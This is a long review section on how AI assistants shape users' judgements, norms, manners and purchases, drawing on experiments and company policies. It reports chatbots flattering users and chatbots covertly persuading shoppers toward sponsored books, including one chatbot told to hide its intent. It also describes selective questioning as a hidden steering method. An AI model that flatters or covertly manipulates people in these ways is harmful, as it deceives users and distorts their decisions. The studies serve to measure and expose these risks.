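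When 500 people tried three kinds of assistant without being told which was which, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, well above the third expected by chance. They said that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the psychologist Anat Perry said that such flattery "makes us feel good." Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* that warning labels lowered people's trust in a sycophantic chatbot but did not reliably reduce its influence, so telling users about the problem may not be enough. A company that compared assistants only by asking users which they liked would probably pick the sycophantic one, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

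### Pushing moral judgements in a chosen direction

A sycophantic assistant strengthens the judgement that a user brings to it. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot could instead persuade people to change their moral judgements. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people read eight short scenarios, such as a manager who promotes a poorly performing relative, or a teacher who hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. They rated how immoral each act was and how much punishment it deserved, both from 1 to 9.

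After each scenario, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot tried to change their judgement, arguing for leniency if they had rated the act above 5 for immorality and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. In the other four rounds, a second chatbot discussed harmless subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the scenario again, and 47 of them rated it a third time about two weeks later.

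In this within-person design, each participant experiences both conditions. A person who judges harshly does so in both, so differences in strictness largely cancel out, and the researchers need fewer participants.

| Condition | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
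| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues estimate the immediate effects at 0.7 to 1.6 SD and the effects after two weeks at 1 to about 2 SD. By comparison, in the research on stealth persuasion, a single open conversation about politics moved opinion by 0.36 SD.

Much of the difference comes from how the researchers standardised the shifts. They divided them by the spread of ratings within each group, which was small because the design separates ratings above the midpoint from those below it and averages several scenarios for each person. Dividing by a small spread gives a large effect. When 42 other people rated the same scenarios in a pilot study, their answers to any one scenario had a standard deviation (SD) of about 2.5 points. Measured against that SD, the shift straight after the conversation was about 0.2 SD towards leniency and 0.5 SD towards strictness.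 These shifts covered about 6% and 16% of the scale, similar to the 9.4 points out of 100 in the UK political experiments.

Chance could also explain some of the change in ratings. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time, and the chatbot always argued for a change in that direction. The unrelated chats would not reveal this drift, because their average mixes high ratings with low ones. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation. An even-handed discussion of the same scenarios would have been a better comparison, since talking about the teacher for five minutes might itself change how people judge him.

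The effect on moral judgements was still present after two weeks, whereas the effects of political conversations had faded considerably after a month. Ratings at the two-week follow-up did not differ reliably from those given straight after the conversation, so the data support the conclusion that the effect lasted, but not the paper's description of it as growing stronger. The participants were a small group of mostly young people at one university.

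The effect on punishment was inconsistent. Ratings of deserved punishment moved slightly in the chatbot's direction right after the conversation, but this overall shift was gone two weeks later. When the chatbot had argued for strictness, though, people did favour more punishment at the follow-up. The researchers had instructed it to target only judgements of immorality, and someone can condemn an act more strongly without wanting a harsher penalty.

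Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because they rated the persuasive chatbot and the one that talked about pets as equally likeable and convincing. But people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them, so asking participants directly would have been a better test.

Cheng and colleagues' two experiments with imagined dilemmas also concern moral judgement, since participants decided whether they had behaved wrongly. With 1,605 participants, the experiments give much firmer evidence that an AI's reply can change such a judgement within minutes. They included no follow-up, so they don't show whether the change lasts.

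### Beliefs about what others do and approve of

An assistant can also change what a user thinks is normal. The critical reply to the expectant father called announcing a pregnancy at six weeks "generally considered early", which is a claim about what other people approve of. The flattering reply called sharing the news natural. A reader who didn't know the custom could have learned a different norm from each reply, and would have found it harder to check than a medical fact. An assistant can make such claims without any data on what most people do or think. The claims come largely from its training text and may fit one country better than another, as when an assistant suggested Christmas to Indian writers.

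These are cases of informational influence, in which the user treats the assistant as a source on how people behave. When a conversation includes several AI agents, the agents themselves can become the group the user tries to conform to. In *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, Feng, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this with donations to Save the Children. Participants received $5 for taking part and said how much of it they would give. They then joined a group chat in which five agents argued for donating, and afterwards chose an amount again.

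The researchers gave some participants agents similar to them in ethnicity, gender, age and occupation, and gave the rest agents with identities picked at random from those that differed from their own. Average donations rose from $0.23 to $1.04 among people who talked to similar agents, and from $0.16 to $0.38 among those who talked to different ones. People with similar agents also reported stronger norms in favour of donating and more pressure to conform. "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same," one of them wrote.

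That remark describes normative influence, although the "others" were software. But the experiment is a pilot, with 29 people in the analysis. Of the 13 with similar agents, 8 increased their donation, compared with 4 of the 16 with different agents. If one fewer person in the first group had done so, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. Nobody took part without agents, so the rise in donations might partly reflect the charity's appeal or being asked twice. The agents also gave reasons to donate, which makes it hard to separate group pressure from the effect of their arguments. The comparison between similar and different agents is more informative, since both groups of agents argued for the same thing.

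Feng and colleagues may also have measured something narrower than the word "norm" suggests. In at least one question, they asked participants whether they felt pressure when the agents in their group were donating. A person can feel that pressure without concluding that people in general give more to charity.

All of this evidence concerns individuals. It shows that an AI's reply can change how people judge their own conduct, and suggests that it can change how they judge other people's conduct and how much pressure they feel to give. There is no comparable evidence that assistants have changed a social norm. That would require many people to form the same belief about what others do or approve of, and to act on it often enough for others to notice.

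Sycophancy might not push a society in one direction on the questions people quarrel about, because two sisters who consult the same assistant about the same row may each hear that she was right. If this happened often enough, it could still weaken the expectation that people apologise after a quarrel, whoever started it. To detect such a change, researchers would need repeated surveys of what people think others expect, from before and after assistants became common. They would also need a way to separate the effect of assistants from other changes over the same period. Yakura and colleagues could attempt this for word use because podcasts had recorded how people talked before ChatGPT, but there is no similar archive of private apologies.

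## Voice, gender and manners

A child can get a smart speaker to replay a song without saying "please" or annoying anyone. Some parents fear that the child will start talking to people in the same way. UNESCO, the United Nations' education, science and culture agency, is concerned that people who spend years giving orders to a woman's voice may come to expect women to obey.

Concerns about gender and manners both assume three steps. First, a pattern recurs when people use an assistant, such as commands without thanks or a female voice that always complies. Second, the repetition creates a habit of speech or a mental association. Third, people apply that habit or association to one another. Evidence for one step doesn't establish the next. For example, a child can snap at a smart speaker and still say "please" to a grandmother.

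Behaving a certain way with an AI could make people behave that way more or less often with one another. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* calls the first effect "practice" and the second "relief". Someone who rants at a chatbot might get used to ranting, or might be less angry with their family afterwards. The evidence the paper reviews points more towards practice.

### UNESCO's argument about female voices

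UNESCO's 2019 report *I'd blush if I could*, named after Siri's reply to a sexist insult, criticises the practice of presenting assistants as female. A passage quoted in *Confronting Concerns* argues that doing this constantly "hard-codes" a connection between a woman's voice and subservience. The passage draws on Calvin Lai, a Harvard unconscious-bias researcher, for the idea that people's gender associations depend on how often they encounter them. As female assistants spread, people encounter "woman" and "assistant" together more often. Lai expects them to see real women as assistants and to penalise women who don't behave like assistants.

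The report also cites the sociologist Safiya Noble, according to TechRadar's *Alexa, Siri, and Google Assistant promote sexist attitudes towards women, says UN*. Noble argues that commands such as "find x" or "call x" teach people, especially children, that women's role is to respond on demand. UN News' *Are robots sexist?* explains that UNESCO blamed the design on the shortage of women in the technical teams that build assistants.

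Companies gave practical reasons for choosing female voices. Microsoft researched voices for its assistant Cortana and found that "a female voice best supports our goal of creating a digital assistant", according to the World Economic Forum's *Hey Siri, you're sexist, finds UN report on gendered technology* (2019). Amazon's testers preferred female voices, though another account traces Alexa's voice to the ship's computer in *Star Trek*. Google launched its assistant with a female voice in 2016, reportedly because the male one sounded warbly.

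User preference doesn't fully answer UNESCO's objection. If people like a woman's voice in this role because they are used to women as secretaries, a company that follows their preference repeats the stereotype. Blakemore (2024) asks in *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?* whether the technology promotes bias or just reflects it, and it could do both.

### Replies to abuse, and what companies changed

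Much of the criticism began in 2017, when the journalist Leah Fessler tested how Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Home responded to verbal abuse. When she made sexual comments, the assistants tended to thank her, evade the remark, flirt or joke, according to *The Digital Mirror* (2025).

Apple then replaced Siri's reply "I'd blush if I could" with a blunter one, Dezeen's *United Nations criticises voice assistants for promoting gender biases* reports. Amazon added a "disengage mode" that stopped Alexa's flirtatious answers. By 2019 Google had added a second voice in nine countries, named its voices after colours and begun choosing the default at random. Microsoft announced a male voice for Cortana in November 2019, and Apple dropped Siri's default female voice in 2021. The University of Technology Sydney's *Most AI assistants are feminine and it's fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse*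 (2026) still describes assistants as "almost always" female by default, but that is less accurate for Apple and Google than it was when UNESCO published its report.

In March 2024, Amazon's Italian branch and the charity ActionAid released an Alexa feature that responds to sexist abuse by explaining how it harms women. Lima and Morisseau (2025) argue in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* that such responses could backfire, because people who feel controlled sometimes do more of what they have been told not to do.

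They also question how large the problem is. UNESCO's report put sexually explicit remarks at 5% or more of all interactions, but companies don't release users' conversations, so outsiders can't check the figure. Researchers have mostly tested assistants with insults they wrote themselves. Users' insults may also be jokes or attempts to see how the assistant will respond.

Lima and Morisseau see more danger in insulting a voice assistant when other people are listening. A boy who hears his father insult Alexa, and hears a coy reply, may conclude that the family finds such insults acceptable. He would then learn an injunctive norm from his father, even if his father never speaks to a woman that way.

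### Do voices strengthen stereotypes?

Some evidence suggests that people apply stereotypes to voices. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Ashley Martin found that people said male voice assistants "got things done" but called female ones "helpful". Clifford Nass and Scott Brave had earlier found that people trusted computer voices more when the voices seemed to match their own gender, and trusted lower-pitched voices more overall.

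Other results are less consistent. *Gender stereotypes and voice assistants* reports two online experiments, with 140 and 397 people, on whether male, female and gender-ambiguous voices activate stereotypes. The findings were mixed, and the topic of conversation made no difference. In *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023), 40 people did a task with an assistant that made mistakes. Men interrupted it more often than women did, whatever the gender of its voice. This does not suggest that female voices invite more disrespect from men, but an experiment with 40 people and three kinds of voice could easily miss such an effect.

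These experiments measured how people described or treated the assistant. To find out whether voices strengthen stereotypes, researchers would need to randomly assign people assistants with different voices and, some months later, measure how they judge or treat women. The closest evidence is research cited in *The Digital Mirror*, in which changing the share of women in image search results shifted people's views of the real share. That supports Lai's point about exposure. But people who search for pictures of engineers may take the results as information about engineers, whereas few people use Siri's voice to learn what women do.

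### Adults who are rude to machines

Adults are rude to chatbots. Lima and Morisseau describe a study by Antonella De Angeli and Sheryl Brahnam of conversations with Jabberwacky, an early chatbot. Insults and sexual remarks were far more frequent and aggressive in these conversations than in those between people, and the researchers concluded that users knew their words were harmless. The study is good evidence for the first step, a repeated pattern, but it counts somewhat against the last step, since these users apparently had separate rules for machines.

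In a later study, people who abused robots online were also more often abusive in their other tweets. The researchers attributed this to personality. A person who is hostile to everyone will be hostile to robots too, so the correlation doesn't show that abusing robots made anyone more abusive elsewhere.

### What children did with a new word

*Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested carry-over by teaching children a word they could not have learned elsewhere. The 22 children, aged five to ten, talked to an animated character on a tablet while a hidden researcher supplied its replies. The character explained that it sometimes began to speak very slowly, and that saying "bungo" would remind it to speed up. After the children practised, a second character, a parent and an unfamiliar researcher each slowed their speech without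 mentioning the word. Parents slowed their speech again at home.

| Who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| Second character | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Parent, in the lab | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| Parent, at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |

Children said "bungo" matter-of-factly to the characters but usually made a joke of it with their parents. One girl laughed and said, "You're not a robot, mama!" before she tried it. With the researcher, most waited patiently for the end of each drawn-out question. Only two of the children who had just said "bungo" to a parent also said it to the researcher. Some of the others may not have realised that it applied, but more likely they thought it would be out of place.

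The University of Washington's *Alexa, Siri make kids bossier?* (2021) presents the findings as reassuring. They suggest that children adjust a new habit to the listener, but the experiment did not measure bossiness. The character openly taught children a neutral word, "bungo", in one session, whereas a child might pick up a commanding tone over years without noticing. The adults also imitated the machine, which gave children a cue that ordinary conversation lacks. Because so few children took part, the true share who would use the word with a stranger could be anywhere from about 5% to 40%.

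Adults can also pick up a machine's language without noticing, as most did in the picture-guessing game run by Yakura and colleagues.

### How people treat the next person

Larger experiments have tested whether interacting with a machine changes how adults treat the next person they meet. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) had 4,171 Americans play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other. Participants played ten rounds with a partner described as either a bot or a person, then ten with another participant. The first partner was always a simple program, so the two groups differed only in what they had been told.

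People cooperated less with a supposed bot, and then less with their next partner, who was human. In the second of two experiments, playing with a supposed bot multiplied the odds of cooperating with the next person by 0.74. For someone who would otherwise cooperate 60% of the time, that lowers the rate to about 53%. The effect was larger in the first experiment, but people who had played with a supposed bot were also more likely to suspect that their next partner wasn't real. There was no such difference in suspicion in the second experiment.

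The first partner's conduct also affected how people treated the next person. People cooperated more if their first partner had played tit for tat, copying their own last move. If that partner had always betrayed them, they cooperated less as the rounds went on. Both effects were about the same whether the first partner was supposedly a bot or a human. A well-behaved bot could therefore encourage cooperation, although in the second experiment this benefit wore off within about five rounds.

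No group skipped the first game, so it's unclear whether playing a bot made people less cooperative or playing a human made them more cooperative. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) leaves the same uncertainty. Across two experiments with 1,261 people, those who had worked on a creative task with an AI rated another person's work more harshly than those who had worked with a supposed human, even when they thought the person being rated would never see the rating.

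Evidence from longer use is less clear. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), daily conversations over 21 days had no single effect on people's social lives. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were more likely to report that it had affected their relationships with family and friends. But they already tended to want more social contact, so the chatbot may not explain the difference.

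### Chatbots that agree or argue

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 students talk to a chatbot about whether economic growth helps the environment. The chatbot always agreed with them, always disagreed, or gave arguments for both sides. The students then discussed the same question by text with a person who followed the researchers' script, disagreeing at first and gradually moving towards a consensus.

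| Chatbot | Students who changed their stance after the chatbot | Replies to the person that expressed agreement | Replies that expressed disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agreed | 33% | 49% | 12% |
| Gave both sides | 31% | 39% | 11% |
| Always disagreed | 59% | 31% | 14% |

Students who had talked to the agreeing chatbot expressed more agreement with the person than those who had talked to the disagreeing one. Neither group differed reliably from the group that heard both sides, so it isn't clear which chatbot caused the gap. Explicit disagreement barely varied between the groups, which suggests that arguing with a chatbot did not make students more argumentative.

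Even the gap in agreement is less certain than the paper's statistics imply, because they treat 502 replies as independent. Each student wrote about six of them, so a few very agreeable students could have had a large influence on the result. The experiment also covered only one topic, on which few people have strong feelings. The result does not conflict with the finding by Cheng and colleagues that flattery made people less willing to apologise, because agreeing with a stranger about economics does not require admitting a fault.

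### Chatbots for people who post abuse

*Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether moderators could use a chatbot to improve people's manners in later conversations. In a field experiment with seven large Reddit communities, the researchers invited people whose comments moderators had removed and a classifier had rated as toxic. About 12% (893 people) agreed to take part without payment. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk with a chatbot or to a control group that had no conversation.

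In the first wave, the chatbots discussed the removed comment. Some used stories, and others appealed to the community's rules. Many users found them condescending, so in the second wave the chatbots were more casual and asked about online behaviour in general. The share of conversations in which users reflected on their behaviour rose from 12% to 34%, while the share with hostility fell from 29% to 11%. One user promised to "spread less toxicity online".

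None of the chatbot's approaches, including the appeal to community norms, measurably improved users' behaviour compared with no conversation. Over the four weeks after the removed comment, the chatbot groups did not differ significantly from the control group in how toxic their comments were or in how many people had another comment removed. Suspensions, which the researchers tracked only in the second wave, did not differ significantly either. Users who had reflected on their behaviour changed no more than those who hadn't.

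Some users may have told the chatbot what they thought it wanted to hear. Others already knew that their comments were abusive, so they did not lack awareness. A modest benefit could also have gone undetected, particularly among people who rarely posted abuse and had little room to improve. The typical conversation had only three messages from each side, and the chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. A newer model or repeated conversations might do better, but either would still have to reach the most abusive users, who were the most likely to be hostile to the chatbot.

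## Product recommendations and advertising

A shopper who asks an assistant for a mystery novel wants help choosing, and a publisher may be willing to pay to influence the answer. The company behind the assistant could sell that influence in three ways:

- A separate advertisement appears beside or below the answer and leaves the recommendations alone.
- Sponsored placement puts the publisher's book first in the list but describes it no more warmly than the others.
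- In active promotion, the company instructs the model to talk the shopper into choosing the sponsored book.

Search engines and online shops have long used separate advertisements and sponsored placement. Active promotion needs software that can write a sales pitch for each shopper, and language models have made this cheap.

### Choosing a book with a chatbot

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared sponsored placement with active promotion in two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Participants browsed a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles and chose one to receive. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books they saw as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

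One group used an ordinary search page, with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that searched the catalogue and showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first. The chatbot described all the books neutrally to one of these groups, but the researchers instructed it to persuade the other three to choose sponsored books. One of those three groups also saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and for another, the researchers also told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

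| What shoppers used | Chose a sponsored book | Extra sponsored choices per 100 shoppers, compared with chance | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2 | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 7 | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, active promotion | 61.2% | 41 | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, active promotion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 36 | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, active promotion with concealed intent | 40.7% | 21 | 9.5% |

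Salvi and colleagues' main finding is that shoppers were nearly three times as likely to choose a sponsored book with a chatbot that promoted them as with a search page. That comparison changes both the interface and the sales pitch. Comparing the two chatbots that differed only in their instructions isolates the effect of the pitch. About 27 in 100 shoppers chose a sponsored book without the pitch and 61 in 100 with it, so the model's wording changed the choices of about 34 in every 100. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no reliable difference.

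The chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the results did not differ reliably between models. The ability to sell on request therefore seems common among leading models.

The task made persuasion fairly easy. The book was free, all five options matched the request, and the researchers had asked people not to look books up elsewhere. Most shoppers had little to weigh against the chatbot's description, like the people who asked Dyslexa about two unfamiliar politicians. Someone spending $900 on a laptop would probably read a few reviews. But the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, and a real advertiser could aim its product at the people most likely to want it.

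### How the chatbots sold the books

The chatbots promoting sponsored books praised those books and made the others sound dull. For example, a chatbot might tell a reader that the sponsored thriller is "a perfect fit" for someone who loves unreliable narrators, and describe the next book as "a crime novel set in Norway". The second description is true, but it gives the reader no reason to want the book.

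Salvi and colleagues had three language models classify the sales techniques in each description, after checking the method against human judgements. Superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books, and connections to the reader's tastes were 65 points more common. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common in descriptions of the other books, and flat wording was 42 points more common. Descriptions of sponsored books were also about 67 words longer. Outright false claims about sponsored books were rare, at about 3 points above the rate for other books.

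Shoppers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot played down the alternatives. Caveats had the strongest association with sponsored choices, followed by flat descriptions and then personal appeals. The chatbots chose techniques in response to each shopper, so these associations don't prove that caveats caused the choices. A shopper who already liked the sponsored book may have prompted the chatbot to find fault with the others.

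If uneven descriptions account for much of an assistant's influence on what people choose, asking for even ones should help. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) starts from tests in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight, at about twice the price of the alternative, when the operator's instructions gently encouraged it. The researchers then tried requests an ordinary user could make, such as asking for a comparison table. The most effective request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero across two OpenAI models. The tests measured only what models recommended, and users would still have to think of making such a request.

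### Whether shoppers noticed, and whether they wanted the book

To measure detection, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or steering. Those who said yes then named the books they thought the system had favoured. A participant's score is the share of those books that really were sponsored, so someone who named two books, one of them sponsored, would score 50%. Anyone who had noticed nothing scored zero. With active promotion, 22.3% of people noticed bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored:

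0.223 × 0.801 = 17.9%.

The score is low mainly because most people did not notice that the chatbot was promoting certain books. Those who did notice could usually identify the books. When the chatbot had instructions to conceal its intent, only 14.6% noticed. It also sold fewer sponsored books, because it toned down its personal appeals and described the other books more fully. Even so, about 14 more shoppers in 100 chose a sponsored book with this chatbot than with the neutral one.

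Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. The share who kept the book ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across groups, with no reliable differences between them. People who had been pressured into books they didn't want should have given them up more readily, so Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction.

The test doesn't support such a strong conclusion. In every group, more than 60% of people preferred a dollar to a book that cost about $7, so most weren't very attached to their choice. With about 400 people per group, the test could also have missed a difference of several percentage points. Nor can it show what people gave up. A reader steered from a book she would have loved to one she quite likes may keep the second without knowing she would have preferred the first.

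The researchers then told participants about the promotion, identified the sponsored books and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups with active promotion. It fell by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by 1.2 points, which could be chance, with the search page. Roughly one in seven people who had kept a book after active promotion therefore changed their minds. Some may have been reacting to an explanation that presented the study as one of manipulation, though people who had used the search page hardly reacted at all. (The researchers later found that they couldn't deliver the e-books and paid out the retail price instead, but nobody knew this during the experiment.)

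### What sponsorship labels changed

With labels and a warning, there were 56 sponsored choices per 100 shoppers, compared with 61 without them, a difference small enough to be chance. A rough calculation from the published margins of error puts the true effect between a reduction of 12 and an increase of 1. The labels and warning did not restore neutral choice, but they may have helped a little. This comparison is also slightly less reliable than the others because the two groups took part about two weeks apart. The labelled group began on 9 February 2026, the day advertising launched in ChatGPT, and may have been more alert to advertising as a result.

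The labelled group's detection score of 35.1% is hard to interpret, because a person who had seen the label might reasonably say that an openly sponsored book isn't evidence of bias, and would then score zero. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people noticed a book was sponsored but didn't connect this with the chatbot's arguments for it. The chatbots used nearly the same sales techniques with and without labels, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

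*Ads for Agents* (2026) summarises research showing that people often fail to recognise advertisements in chatbot answers even when the answer discloses them, whereas labelling an item "Sponsored" makes an AI agent less likely to select it. Labels could therefore protect people who shop through an agent more than people who read the labels themselves.

Advertising labels are also hard to apply when an assistant steers shoppers through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulates a shopping assistant that does this. Suppose the sponsor's phone has the best camera but a poor battery. The assistant asks how much the shopper cares about photographs and recommends the phone that fits the answer, but it never asks about battery life, which the shopper cares about more. The recommendation follows from what the shopper said, and no sentence in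 the conversation is an advertisement that could be labelled. The simulation used no human shoppers, so it shows that the method is possible but not how well it would work.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements on 9 February 2026 with adults in the United States on ChatGPT's Free plan or its cheapest paid plan, Go. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company promised to label advertisements as sponsored and keep them visually separate from answers. The advertisements normally appear below the answer, and the company is also testing some that appear while ChatGPT generates an image.

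By the end of August, OpenAI's advertising business was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. By then OpenAI was offering advertising in 89 countries.

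According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system chooses which advertisement to show based on the current conversation, the advertisement's text and landing page, and the advertiser's hints about when it would be relevant. If the user allows personalisation, the system can also use past chats and ChatGPT's memory. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks, and not the conversations. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns and runs the advertising auction.

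When several advertisements are eligible, OpenAI weighs relevance and the advertisers' bids. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, describe the method as a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In the standard version,

score = bid × relevance,

and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's score. Suppose one shoe shop bids $2.00 per click with a relevance of 0.5, and another bids $1.50 with a relevance of 0.8. Their scores are 1.0 and 1.2, so the second shop wins despite its lower bid, and pays 1.0 / 0.8 = $1.25. This rewards advertisements that fit the conversation, which suits users and also brings OpenAI more clicks.

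OpenAI's main promise to users, which it calls answer independence, is that advertisements do not affect ChatGPT's answers. The advertising system runs separately from the chat model, and advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter answers. ChatGPT has no access to the advertisements unless a user asks about one. However, the advertising system can use the conversation, including ChatGPT's replies, so if ChatGPT recommends trail running shoes, an advertisement for them can follow.

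The company shows no advertisements to accounts it believes belong to people under 18, or near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. It doesn't currently accept political advertising. Some health and financial companies can advertise, but not beside sensitive conversations. People on the Free plan can turn off advertisements if they accept lower usage limits.

Of the three designs, ChatGPT's standard advertisements are separate advertisements, which none of Salvi's five groups saw, so the experiment does not measure their effect. It also provides no evidence that OpenAI steers ChatGPT's answers, because GPT-5.2 promoted books on the researchers' instructions. It does show what a company could do with such a model.

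A newer format comes closer to active promotion. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. People who click an advertisement in the test can talk to an AI agent sponsored by a business. MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* described an earlier trial in which agents answered questions, recommended products and collected potential customers' details. OpenAI labels conversations with Sponsored Agents as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and the user's earlier chat, according to *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최 [Choi], 2026).

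The closest match to an advertiser's agent in Salvi's experiment is the labelled chatbot, which still sold sponsored books to 56% of shoppers. But those shoppers had no other guide to the catalogue. Someone who clicks on a shoe company's advertisement and talks to its agent knows whose agent it is, and can go back to ChatGPT for another opinion. If OpenAI published the results, the September test could help show whether people keep that in mind after ten minutes of friendly conversation.

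### Incentives and the cost of losing trust

Critics doubt that the separation will last. *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) notes that in 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called combining advertising with AI "uniquely unsettling". The company changed course amid internal projections of a $14 billion loss. The centre argues that advertisers won't be satisfied with ads in a labelled box when ChatGPT's appeal lies in its personal conversations. Users have no way to check whether OpenAI has subtly adjusted answers to favour a product.

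OpenAI's revenue goals support this argument. The company aims for $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). The 2030 target is 100 times the rate it reached in August. Adding users and countries would provide some of the increase, but OpenAI would also have to earn far more from each user. It has already changed its descriptions of advertising slightly. In February it said it would show the most relevant advertisement first, and its help page now mentions bids as well. By August, most campaigns either paid per click or used bidding designed to produce outcomes such as sales. The company also plans to explore "more native" ways for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT.

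None of these changes breaks the promise about answers. Breaking it could be expensive, because people who suspected that ChatGPT's advice was for sale could move to a competitor. They could include subscribers on the more expensive plans, who see no advertisements but rely on the same answers. Salvi's debriefing is a small example, as some people lost interest in their chosen book once they learned that the chatbot had been trying to sell it. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the advertisements.

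Those measures show how people react to advertisements they can see. Fear of losing trust restrains a company only if someone would find out, and about 85% of the people exposed to concealed promotion in Salvi's study did not notice it. A secret instruction to favour sponsors might leak, since employees would have to write it and advertisers would have to know what they were buying. A slight, unintended bias towards sponsors from training would be harder to discover, and OpenAI has released unintended behaviour before, in the sycophancy of its April 2025 update. The business OpenAI would lose if people stopped trusting it is a good reason to expect that it will not openly sell its answers, but a weaker reason to expect that commercial pressure will never affect them. Outside audits and consumer law could provide some of the missing scrutiny.

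### How other companies' policies compare

Google, Microsoft, Meta, Perplexity and Anthropic have made different choices. Qiu and Mei compared their official documents as of May 2026.

| Product | Documented policy | Closest design |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results | Advertisements above or below the summary, and within it in some countries | Separate advertisement |
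| Microsoft Copilot | Advertisements below the answer, with an "ad voice" explaining how they relate to the conversation | Separate advertisement, with some generated sales text |
| Meta AI | Help with shopping; no disclosed paid placement in chats | None disclosed |
| Perplexity | Product cards that companies cannot pay to appear in | None |
| Anthropic's Claude | No advertisements, no advertiser influence on answers and no unrequested product placement | None |

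Google treats advertising differently in its search summaries and its chatbot. According to Fortune (2026), Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for advertisements in the Gemini app. In May, Qiu and Mei found no official document describing advertisements in the app.

A chat without advertisements can still have a commercial use. Meta may use what people tell Meta AI to choose the advertisements and posts they see on its other apps. Someone who asks Meta AI about hiking boots could get an impartial answer and then see advertisements for boots on Instagram. Anthropic's promise goes furthest, covering the text of the answers as well as the space around them. It also costs Anthropic less than it would cost Google, whose main business is advertising.

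Qiu and Mei's comparison leaves out Amazon, which has the most obvious conflict of interest. Amazon runs the shop, sells its own brands there in competition with other sellers, charges companies for advertising and provides the assistant that helps people choose.

### Favourite brands and self-preference

Qiu and Mei separate paid advertising from two other commercial influences on an assistant's recommendations. One is self-preference, in which a company's assistant favours the company's own products, and the other is steering by outsiders, such as a seller who rewrites a product description so that AI systems will choose it. All three could put the same product at the top of the list, but the remedies differ: disclosure for advertising, competition law for self-preference and better security against outsiders.

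Models also favour some brands over others, possibly without anyone having decided that they should. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) tested the recommendations of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models on many topics, varying the user and the wording. On at least half of the topics, each model put its favourite among its top five more than 80% of the time. The favourite may be the best option, or the one that the training text mentions most. Either way, advertisers would pay a great deal to have their brand recommended so consistently to a billion people.

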